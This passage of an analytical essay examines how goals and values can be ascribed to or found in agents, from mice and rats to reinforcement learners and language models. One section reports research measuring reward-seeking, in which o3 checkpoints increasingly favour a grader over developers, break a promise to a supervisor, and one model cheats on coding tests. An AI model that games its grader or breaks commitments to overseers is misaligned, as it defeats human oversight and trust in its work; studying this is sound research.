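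Here p(action) is the probability that the goal hypothesis assigns to the action the system takes, and E is the average over what the system does. Under the hypothesis, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so actions with higher expected utility are more likely. The number β is the system's assumed competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. Trying every β means a clumsy system can still count as pursuing the goal. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because the hypothesis adds as few other assumptions as possible at each level of competence.

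In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the hypothesis fits best at β = log 2, where it also predicts 80 percent. Its average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would average log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

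| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 percent | 0.19 |
| 50 percent | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

They also computed the score for agents in a small grid with a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blew the agents towards it. As the agents' choices became more random, the score fell towards zero. Enlarging the goal area made the task easier and also lowered the score for the task's own goal, although the agents still acted perfectly, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for a goal rather than the strength of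 the agent's motivation.

If we treat the turns of the coin-tossing device, which satisfied every axiom of formal praxeology, as random choices, the measure gives it a score of zero for every goal, which agrees with common sense. The measure's weakness is that the result changes if we count the coin as something the device observes. The device then always turns left on heads and right on tails, so it gets the highest possible score for the goal of turning as the coin indicates.

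MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the choice of variables. Any policy without randomness scores the maximum for goals about its own actions, so they recommend measuring goals about something else, such as where the agent ends up. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

### The argument that no such measure is objective

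*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, from August 2025, concludes that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of variables. One of its cases is a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches every corner and a mouse that wanders about both score zero. This is Taylor's objection again. MacDermott and colleagues had presented the same result as a virtue, because they wanted no system to count as pursuing an outcome it cannot affect. That seems right for a thermostat in a sealed box but is plainly wrong for a hungry mouse. An experimenter could avoid the problem by also testing the mouse in grids that contain cheese, but then the evidence for what it is doing in the empty grid would come from its behaviour in the other grids.

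The next difficulty the paper raises is how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not settle for cream cheese. Each new experiment can distinguish between some of these possibilities, but one can always add another condition. Other agents add another difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects the first to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

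The paper concludes that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. This is largely right about behavioural scores, and MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe theirs as a measure of evidence. But "not objective" wrongly suggests that the score is arbitrary. Once the variables and possible goals are fixed, the mouse's score is 0.19 whoever calculates it. The score depends on those choices as a car's speed depends on a frame of reference, which doesn't mean that the car has no speed. When several choices of variables predict behaviour equally well, behaviour gives no reason to prefer one, so it makes sense to examine the system's internal workings.

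The paper casts doubt on whether a network's goal can be found by looking inside it. It describes training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then training other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a goal can be realised in so many ways that the weights contain no common trace of it. That may be right, but sorting points into two groups is a limited example of a goal. The experiment also looked for a way of encoding the task that hundreds of separately trained networks shared, which isn't needed when studying one network's activity while it works, as the Sokoban researchers did.

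### What a represented goal consists of

A rat has learned to run to the left arm of a maze for water, and an experimenter moves the water to the right arm. If the rat soon stops running left, psychologists take this as evidence that it had a goal. If it keeps running left, it was following a habit. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use tests of this kind to explain what a goal adds to a disposition to behave. A goal combines with what the agent learns about the world to determine what the agent does.

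Goals also combine in a way that behaviours don't. Suppose a rat has one route that passes a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that passes the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the two goals first and then works out a route, it collects all three. A system that stores only a policy, like the trained robot, can combine only the routes.

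Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from the study of language between the form of an expression and its meaning. They propose that in reinforcement learning, rewards are the form, and the meaning is the preferences over ways of behaving that the rewards express. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Two agents can thus have the same goal in different forms, as when one person resolves to eat out less and another to cook at home more.

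Some goals also cannot be expressed as an ordinary reward, which is calculated from the present situation alone. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that this is true of some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose the cleaning robot's makers will accept a robot that goes clockwise round both rooms, or anticlockwise round both, but not one that mixes the two. Let c₁ and a₁ be the rewards for going clockwise and anticlockwise in the first room, and c₂ and a₂ those in the second. The acceptable robots earn c₁ + c₂ and a₁ + a₂, and the unacceptable ones earn c₁ + a₂ and a₁ + c₂. The acceptable robots' combined reward equals that of the unacceptable ones, so the acceptable robots cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the makers choose. A reward that also depended on what the robot had done in the previous room would solve the problem.

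Anyone looking for a goal inside a machine may miss it if they search for only one form of representation. The goal may not even be a separate component. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a set of preferences over distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. On this account, the goal determines which situations the agent distinguishes. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass the café. If agents work this way, an engineer could not replace the goal and leave the agent's picture of the world unchanged, as they can with a planner that stores its goal separately.

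An agent may also represent something other than what we would call its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a hypothetical mouse that learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In the terms used here, the goal of finding cheese is built in, because cheese shaped the habit, while the goal of finding something yellow is represented. A lemon left in the maze would fit the represented goal but not the built-in one.

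### An agent that does not know its goal

A system might even contain its goal and still be unable to find out what it is. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, describes such a design, which he calls an *oblivious agent*. Its utility in a state *s*, given its knowledge *K*, is

u(s,K) = −k(u′(s)) + u′(s)

The term u′ is a hidden function that scores states. The term k measures how much the agent knows about u′, and the minus sign makes that knowledge costly. Garcia adds three constraints:

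- The agent can use u′ to score a state it is considering, but cannot examine or change it.
- Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score.
- It cannot deliberately delete anything from its memory.

Garcia intends this to keep a machine's behaviour acceptable to its designers. If the agent does something they dislike, they will correct it, and it will learn something about u′ from the correction, which lowers its utility. Suppose one state has a hidden score of 10, but the designers would certainly object, and what the agent learned as a result would lower its utility by 8. Another state has a hidden score of 5, and nobody would object. The first state is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and the second is worth 5, so the agent chooses the second. Garcia concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what its designers want and do that, whatever function they had hidden inside it.

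The hidden goal is built in, and the agent consults it at every step without knowing what it is. Whether the goal is also represented depends on what we count as the agent. Replacing the contents of the box would change the scores and therefore the agent's choices, so the whole machine contains a state that steers its behaviour. But nothing in the agent's model of the world or of itself stands for that goal, and the part that reasons cannot reason about it. Similarly, a person may be able to tell at once whether a melody is right without knowing what makes it so.

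The design shows that knowing a purpose is separable from using it, but it is a poor example of purpose without representation. The agent has to predict what its designers will think and how much a correction would teach it, and it has to avoid both disapproval and knowledge. These are fairly elaborate represented goals. If the penalty for knowledge is large enough, they determine most of the agent's behavior and the hidden function has very little effect.

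Garcia's paper reports no experiment. He thought one was probably not yet possible because no agent understood other minds well enough, and he was unsure whether the design could be applied to language models. He also saw a gap in the design, since the agent might find it easiest to change what its designers want.

### Reading a goal location from a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, combines behavioural tests of a model with a search of its internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to move to the goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

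The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it completed the subgoal of fetching the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who watched only the runs with a door would have had no reason to suspect this tendency.

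The team used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity, to identify what each square of the grid contained. The better kind of probe was right about 70 percent of the time. It placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even in the largest grids. The decoded map was blurred and especially inaccurate for walls.

On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on this blurred, decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many failures came from a poor representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the real grid accounted for the model's moves somewhat better than the decoded map did. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for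 the agent and the goal, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for a move to suit one of them.

Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time using activity from just before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5 percent using activity from after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For longer sequences, the earlier activity gave better predictions. With it, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The model apparently had a rough plan at the start and narrowed its focus to the next step as it reasoned.

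These results don't yet show that the goal's location affects the model's choices, because a probe can detect information that a network never uses. To test whether the model uses the location, the team replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent stood elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when the team did this in all layers at once, and only at the text positions that described the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activity in one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether the model uses the information the probes found.

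Probing has a further limit that better probes would not remove. The prompt names the goal square and the model has to read the prompt, so its activity should contain the square's location. Its activity also contains information about the walls, and nobody thinks the model is pursuing those. The square would count as a represented *goal* because of its role in choosing moves, and a probe that reads off the square's position cannot detect that role.

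### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a language model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The behaviour is identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs.

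They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and developers who prefer the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the preferences. The documents never showed models acting on these preferences, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had read about. The team then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

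grader gap = (how often the style appears when the grader wants it) − (how often it appears when the developers want it)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developers'. The two preferences must conflict because in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a change in style did not show whose preference they were trying to satisfy.

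The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the pull of the grader grew as training went on, while preferences between the other parties changed little. In a further test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the rates:

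| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

When the grader rewarded honesty, the documents described the developers' leadership as wanting the task finished, so the late version went against the leadership's wishes in both cases.

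To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party (the user, the grader or the leadership) and tested whether the gap would identify that party. It usually did, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, a safety research group. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

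Unlike a probe, this experiment changes a belief. The model's behaviour changes as a result, much as with the rat and the water, so its beliefs about the grader must be among the things that influence its behaviour. The inference is weaker because training on documents produces a new model and may change more than the intended belief, and because the trend over training comes from a single run.

The experiment establishes less about the goal than it may seem to. When someone hears a forecast of rain and brings an umbrella, we infer from the effect of their belief about rain that they want to stay dry. Højmark and colleagues likewise infer a tendency to seek approval from the effect of the model's beliefs about its grader. But training may have built in that tendency as a rule that takes in "the grader likes X" and outputs X, with no state that represents approval as an outcome. Their definition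 of reward-seeking requires the model to represent its grader, but not to separately represent the grader's approval as a goal. The definition also covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else.

The same paper cites an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader and pushed the model's activity away from it during training. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which shows that the model uses the representation, something probing alone can't show. But the intervention could have weakened either the model's wish to please the grader or only its awareness that there was one. To tell which, an experimenter would have to change only the model's goal, leaving its beliefs about the grader intact, and see whether it then used those beliefs to do something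 else.

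## Valuation: whether choosing requires scoring the options

An agent that has a goal still has to pick an action. "Value" can mean three different things here, and an agent can have one without the others. The planner scores several routes and drives the best one. Mises inferred a scale of values behind every choice from the mere fact that people take one thing and give up another.

*Utility* is a number that an observer assigns to outcomes to describe an agent's choices. *Reward* is a score the agent receives during training. A *stored estimate* is the agent's internal estimate of how good an action or outcome is, such as an entry in a value function. In the terms used so far, utility is ascribed, reward can build a value into an agent, and a stored estimate represents a value.

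### Utility as a description of choices

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function fits any sufficiently consistent set of preferences. The preferences are among lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of coffee and a 30 percent chance of water, and they must meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
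- *Transitivity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

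p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where the x's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities.

An observer can work out *u* from choices alone. Suppose a woman likes coffee best, then tea, then water. We set *u*(coffee) = 1 and *u*(water) = 0, offer her either tea or a gamble between coffee and water, and raise the chance of coffee until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 70 percent, *u*(tea) = 0.7. Utilities of 10, 7 and 0 would describe her choices just as well, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary under the theorem.

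The proof assumes nothing about how she reaches her choices. She could read them off a list that somebody else wrote, and if the list were consistent, she would still have a utility function. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that she chooses as if she were maximising utility. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the view that people do compare values. He also distinguishes utility in economics, which summarises a pattern of preferences, from the value he defends, which is something in the mind that causes choices.

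Some choosers do not have a utility function. A flat-hunter might take the cheaper of two flats if their rents differ by more than 100 euros, and the larger one otherwise. Flat A costs 800 euros and has 40 square metres, B costs 880 and has 50, and C costs 960 and has 60. She takes B over A and C over B, but A over C. No utility function fits these choices, because u(A) would have to be both lower and higher than u(C). Her rule stayed the same throughout, although a follower of Mises could say that her ranking changed from one choice to the next. She uses some numbers when she compares rents and sizes, but she plainly chooses without ever calculating how good a flat is overall.

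### Learning without a stored estimate

An agent can also learn from reward without storing an estimate of what its actions are worth. A simulated rat has a left lever and a right lever and stores one number for each, w(left) and w(right). It presses left with probability

p(left) = exp(w(left)) / [exp(w(left)) + exp(w(right))]

Both numbers start at 0, so p(left) = 0.5. The rat presses left once and earns a reward of 1.

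It then applies a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. The version here is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* sets out in general form. Each number changes by

step size × reward × (the slope of log p(action taken) with respect to that number)

For the pressed lever the slope is 1 − p(left) = 0.5, and for the other lever it is −p(right) = −0.5. With a step size of 1, w(left) becomes 0.5 and w(right) becomes −0.5. The new probability of pressing left is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731.

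Neither number estimates what a lever is worth. The left lever gave a reward of 1, but its number is 0.5. If the rat presses left again and gets another 1, the number rises to 0.77 and the probability of pressing left rises to 0.82, although the lever's reward has not changed. If the rat instead presses right and gets 1, the numbers become −0.23 for left and 0.23 for right, and the rat presses right with probability 0.61. Each lever has then given 1 for one press, so a rat that stored average rewards would have a 1 for both, but this rat favours the lever it pressed last.

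Hayden and Niv give an example with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns a policy this way may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

Because 0.5 is more than −0.5, the rat does rank left above right in a thin sense. But a loaded die also has unequal tendencies, and nobody thinks that it ranks its faces as better and worse. The rat's numbers differ from the die's because reward produced them, which is a reason to say that training has built a valuation into the rat, but not that the rat represents one. And even if any set of tendencies counts as a ranking, some choosers still don't favour any option. Sripada mentions that the best policy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time.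 A player who does this gives the three moves equal weight and still chooses one.

Sripada draws a different lesson from that game. He argues that because the learned policy is optimal, it conveys that playing this way maximises expected value. It does so to someone who knows that the training succeeded, but the player has only the weights, which don't show whether it was trained.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, have a better objection. They accept that a policy-gradient agent needs no stored values to act, but argue that it needs values to learn. In the lever example, a press leads only to its immediate reward, but in longer tasks an agent has to credit an action with all the rewards that come later. The cleaning robot, for example, gets no reward when it docks, so docking would never become more likely if its updates used only the immediate reward.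 The learner therefore has to add up the later rewards, and this sum estimates the value of docking from a single run. Fox and Loewenstein call such estimates "volatile" because the learner discards them after each update.

In a footnote, they describe an exception even to this. Some policy-gradient methods keep a running trace of recent actions, and when a reward arrives, it strengthens the actions in the trace. Such a learner never computes the sum, although one could calculate the value from what it keeps.

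Fox and Loewenstein show that an agent learning to maximise delayed reward needs some signal of how well its actions turned out, but they don't show that choosing requires one. After training, an engineer can delete the rewards, their sums and the update rule, and the policy will still pick actions. Learning doesn't always depend on reward either. Sripada's list of ways an agent could select actions includes a habit mechanism that repeats each action in proportion to how often the agent has done it before.

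### The devaluation test

Moving a rat's water to the other arm of a maze is one way to tell a goal from a habit. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine used another, in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994): change how much the rat wants the outcome, and see whether it still works for it. The test has three stages:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
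2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food worthless to the rat, for example by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness.
3. They put the rat back with the lever but deliver no food, so that pressing cannot teach it what the food is now worth.

If the rat presses the lever less at the start of the last stage than a rat that still wants the food, it must have combined what it knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

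Suppose the simulated rat's left lever delivers a raisin and its right lever a nut, and we then make raisins worthless. Neither of the rat's two numbers represents raisins, so it still presses left with probability 0.731. Pressing left and getting a worthless raisin would not change this probability, because the update is multiplied by the reward, which is now 0. The probability would fall only if the rat pressed left and got an unpleasant raisin, or pressed right and got a rewarding nut.

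According to *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, a model-based agent, or planner, instead represents where each action leads and, separately, how desirable that outcome is. Here it stores that the left lever gives a raisin and the right lever a nut, and that a raisin is worth 1 and a nut 0.4. When the raisin's worth drops to 0, the planner compares 0 with 0.4 and switches to the right lever at once.

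| Agent | What it stores | First choice after raisins become worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learner | A weight for each lever | Left, with probability 0.731 as before |
| Value learner | Left is worth 1, right is worth 0.4 | Left |
| Planner | Left gives a raisin, right a nut; a raisin is worth 0, a nut 0.4 | Right |

The value learner fails too, although it scores its options every time it chooses. Its score for the left lever depends only on the rewards the lever gave in the past, not on the raisin. So the test detects whether an agent connects its actions to their outcomes and the outcomes to what it wants, rather than whether it stores values.

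This is why some researchers regard passing the test as the mark of goal-directed action. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) cites Dickinson and Balleine for the view that such action depends on both a belief-like link between action and outcome and a separate link between outcome and value. If someone acts *in order to* get a raisin, losing all interest in raisins should remove her reason for acting. The test checks this directly, in a way similar to McCarthy's test for deliberate actions.

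Passing the devaluation test is good evidence that an agent represents a goal, but a habit can produce the same behavior. An engineer could train a policy learner on thousands of episodes in which it was sometimes full of raisins and sometimes not, with its fullness as one of its inputs. It would then press right whenever it was full, without representing what the left lever delivers. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to devalue the raisin in a way that had never occurred in training. Failing the test shows only that this action was a habit at the time. The agent may still be capable of acting for a goal, as a person may be even if she drives to her old office out of habit on a Saturday.

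The planner would also pass the test without numbers, because it would still switch if it stored only that nuts are wanted and raisins are not. To pass, an agent has to distinguish outcomes worth pursuing from those that are not, but it doesn't have to score them on a scale.

### The dispute over values in the brain

Whether people and animals store values is a question for neuroscience. Many researchers believe that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, encode the worth of each option on a single scale, and that we choose by comparing those values. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* summarises the evidence, including the finding that some of these neurons respond to an odour that signals a certain juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill.

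Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally uses such a scale. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. This response looks like the result of a comparison, but a stored value should be an input to one. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and some respond less to better options. Anything that influences choice, such as attention or the vigour of a movement, will also correlate with a value that experimenters have inferred from choices. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode amounts of value, a new combination of two pictures that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice should have the same effect as one picture that signals 0.2. They knew of no one who had run this test.

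They also describe a behavioural experiment in which people learned which of two options was more often rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less often punishing. When the experimenters mixed the pairs, people tended to choose the less punishing option over the less rewarding one, although a chance of reward is plainly better than a chance of punishment. A policy learner could make this mistake because the less punishing option had been the better choice in its original pair.

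Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, reviewed such findings and concluded that policy-gradient models explain them more simply than models with learned values. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* later compared a policy-learning model with a value-learning model that had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better.

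*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* provides evidence on the other side. Its experiments also changed which options people had to compare, and in some of the new comparisons people still preferred the relatively better option. The paper treats this as evidence against policy learning, because a new comparison requires a new policy. Hayden and Niv treat a very similar transfer as evidence for policy learning. The two readings assume different learners. An agent that stores one weight per option will carry its preferences over to new pairs, but one that stores a separate policy for each pair will not. Until researchers specify which learner they mean, results of this kind cannot settle whether people store values.

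Sripada answers the critics partly with brain-imaging studies, in which activity in a few regions rises with the expected value of foods, faces, money and much else, and predicts how people trade one good against another. He also argues that a brain would struggle to manage without a common scale. Trading off 20 kinds of good directly involves 190 pairs, but a common scale needs only 20 values. This shows that values help and is a good reason to expect brains to use them often, but it doesn't show that choosing is impossible without them.

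Sripada also discusses rules of thumb like the flat-hunter's. He says such a rule may bypass overall value, but people learn which rule to use in each situation, and experiments suggest that they do so by estimating how good each rule's results are for the time it takes. This may well be true of people, but requiring it of every agent would lead to a regress. The agent would also need a way of choosing how to evaluate its rules, and at some point it must use a method without first choosing it. Sripada presents the common scale only as an empirical hypothesis about human beings, which could turn out to be false in some areas. So even this thorough defence of stored values gives no reason to think that a machine without them cannot choose.

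### A car that expects to reach the top

In the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a car has to park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine. It must first move away from its goal, reversing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, solved the problem without using any reward.

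Their agent works by *active inference*. It predicts what it will sense and reduces the mismatch between prediction and sensation, either by revising its picture of the world or by acting so that the prediction comes true. More exactly, it minimises *free energy*, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise (the negative log probability) of what it senses. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers specified a desired distribution of states, concentrated on the parking place.
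2. They designed a training landscape with extra forces that carried any car to that place, and adjusted the forces until the car's long-run distribution came close to the desired one.
3. The agent spent 16 trials in this landscape with its own actions switched off. Random pushes moved it about, and it learned how the forces brought it back.
4. The researchers removed the extra forces, switched the agent's actions on and prevented any further learning.

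The agent still expected the landscape to carry it to the parking place. When this did not happen, it used the engine to cancel the difference between the motion it sensed and the motion it expected. The car backed up the opposite slope, climbed the hill and stayed there, even when the researchers added gusts of wind. As they lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations step by step, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed, then wavered at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

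This agent does not score options. Its model of the world doesn't include its actions, which remove any mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. Friston and colleagues concluded that one can do without the notions of reward, value and utility.

The usual objection is that the agent's expectations do the work of reward. The mathematics supports it. In later versions of active inference, the agent compares the states it predicts, Q, with a distribution of preferred states, P*, and tries to reduce

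D(Q‖P*) = E[log Q(s)] − E[log P*(s)]

where E is the average over the predicted states. To reduce the second part, the agent must reach states with a high log P*(s), exactly as if log P*(s) were a reward. (The first part favours keeping several states open, so the two approaches are not quite identical.) *Active inference* (2019) converted the rewards of a small game into preferences of this kind and found that the active-inference agent behaved almost exactly like a reinforcement learner that also used a model of the game. For the mountain car itself, *Bayesian policy selection using active inference* (2019) states that finding the preferences that match a given reward is equivalent to learning a value function.

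*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four ways of specifying preferences for an agent in a grid. Giving the agent intermediate goals improved its performance, but it learned less about the grid. Designers of reinforcement learners often add intermediate rewards, also to improve performance.

Friston and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the forces in the training landscape encode "an implicit cost-function", and that value is simply negative free energy. The researchers chose the parking place and calculated forces that led there, and so solved the hardest part of the problem before the agent began to learn.

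*Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* replies that explaining behaviour by reward is circular, because psychologists define reward as whatever reinforces behaviour. It says evolution, by contrast, can explain why an animal expects to be in states that keep it alive. But evolution can explain rewards just as well. It could have made sugar rewarding because sugar kept animals alive, and in some simulations agents evolve networks that evaluate their situation.

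It is also unclear whether such an expectation is a belief. Yon and colleagues point out that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires should lead us to change the world. One state can't easily do both, since a person reaching for a mug has to represent both that her hand is still empty and that she wants it to hold the mug. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, answers that the division is unnecessary because desire is a layered kind of inference that ends in confidence about particular courses of action. The mountain car favours Yon and colleagues, because an expectation that an agent keeps against the evidence and acts to fulfil works like a desire. In the last stage, the agent's expectation about the forces was false, and the researchers had switched off the learning that could have corrected it.

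So the simulation shows that an agent can reach a difficult goal without comparing options or storing a value for each state, but something in the agent or its training may still have to favour some states over others.

### Whether every goal is a reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising a single number, summed over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report exactly when the hypothesis holds if a goal is understood as a set of preferences among outcomes. A reward that depends only on the current situation can express those preferences if and only if they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, which governs how later outcomes count.

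Reasonable goals can violate these conditions. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two things, such as a walk on the beach with breakfast, or justice with happiness. If an agent considers one such good neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, no reward can express its preferences.

Independence fails in a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 5 million, an 89 percent chance of 1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. If u(nothing) = 0, the first preference implies

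u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.89 × u(1 million)

and therefore 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million). The second preference implies the opposite. No utilities fit both, so a reward cannot capture this kind of caution about risk. One can call these people irrational, but they are certainly pursuing goals.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes a bolder claim by David Silver and colleagues, who suggested that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to develop perception, language and social skills. Glukhov objects that the robot might instead get rid of everything that makes a mess, including pets and children. This is a fair objection to that reward, but it doesn't show that every reward would fail, and he accepts that a designer could add the missing constraints to the reward. His further point is harder to answer. He argues that somebody then has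 to know the constraints and settle the trade-offs beforehand, and the reward only records those decisions.

Even if the reward hypothesis were true of every goal, that would not prove that agents must score their options. The hypothesis is about whether a designer or observer can express a goal as a reward. Like the utility theorem, it does not specify what the agent stores.

### Motives without evaluation, and goals that agents choose

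In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), the philosopher Aaron Sloman rejected the assumption that every motive rests on an expected benefit. He argued that a motive can arise much as a reflex does, when a mechanism detects some pattern and produces a new goal. Evolution may have kept the mechanism because the resulting behaviour happened to be useful, but the animal need not expect or receive any reward.

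We could build this into the planner. Whenever the robot detects a closed door, a rule adds "find out what is behind it" to its list of targets. The robot then represents a goal and works out how to reach it, but it never judges that looking behind doors is good. When a door competes with a dirty floor, the robot could compare their values, but it could also take the newest target first. A fixed order like this resolves the conflict without comparing values, though sometimes badly. If Sloman is right, representing a purpose and valuing it are separate abilities.

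Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, also wants agents that generate their own goals, but his agents do evaluate them. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching whatever goal it has set itself. For each possible goal, V is the reward it can in fact expect, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. Gershman proposes that it should choose goals by the total prediction error it can expect, which after cancellation comes to

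U = V − V̂

Suppose a robot can reach its dock with V = 0.9 and already estimates 0.9, so U = 0. It cannot reach the ceiling and its estimate reflects that, so U is also 0 there. It could open a door with V = 0.6 but estimates only 0.2, so U = 0.4, and it works on the door. As it improves, its estimate rises to 0.6, U falls to 0, and it moves on to something else. It gains nothing by labelling every state as rewarding, because a reward it fully expects produces no prediction error.

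Gershman connects this with experiments on children. When adults asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adults invited them to play a game to get a pencil, the children tended to choose one they had to jump for, and then pursued that inefficient goal efficiently.

The agent chooses its goals but not the formula it uses to choose them. Gershman notes that one can always rewrite such a two-level problem as an ordinary single-reward problem by including the agent's inner state in the description of its situation. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore accept everything he says. The advantage he claims for two levels is mainly practical, since an agent that has settled on a goal can ignore anything irrelevant to it.

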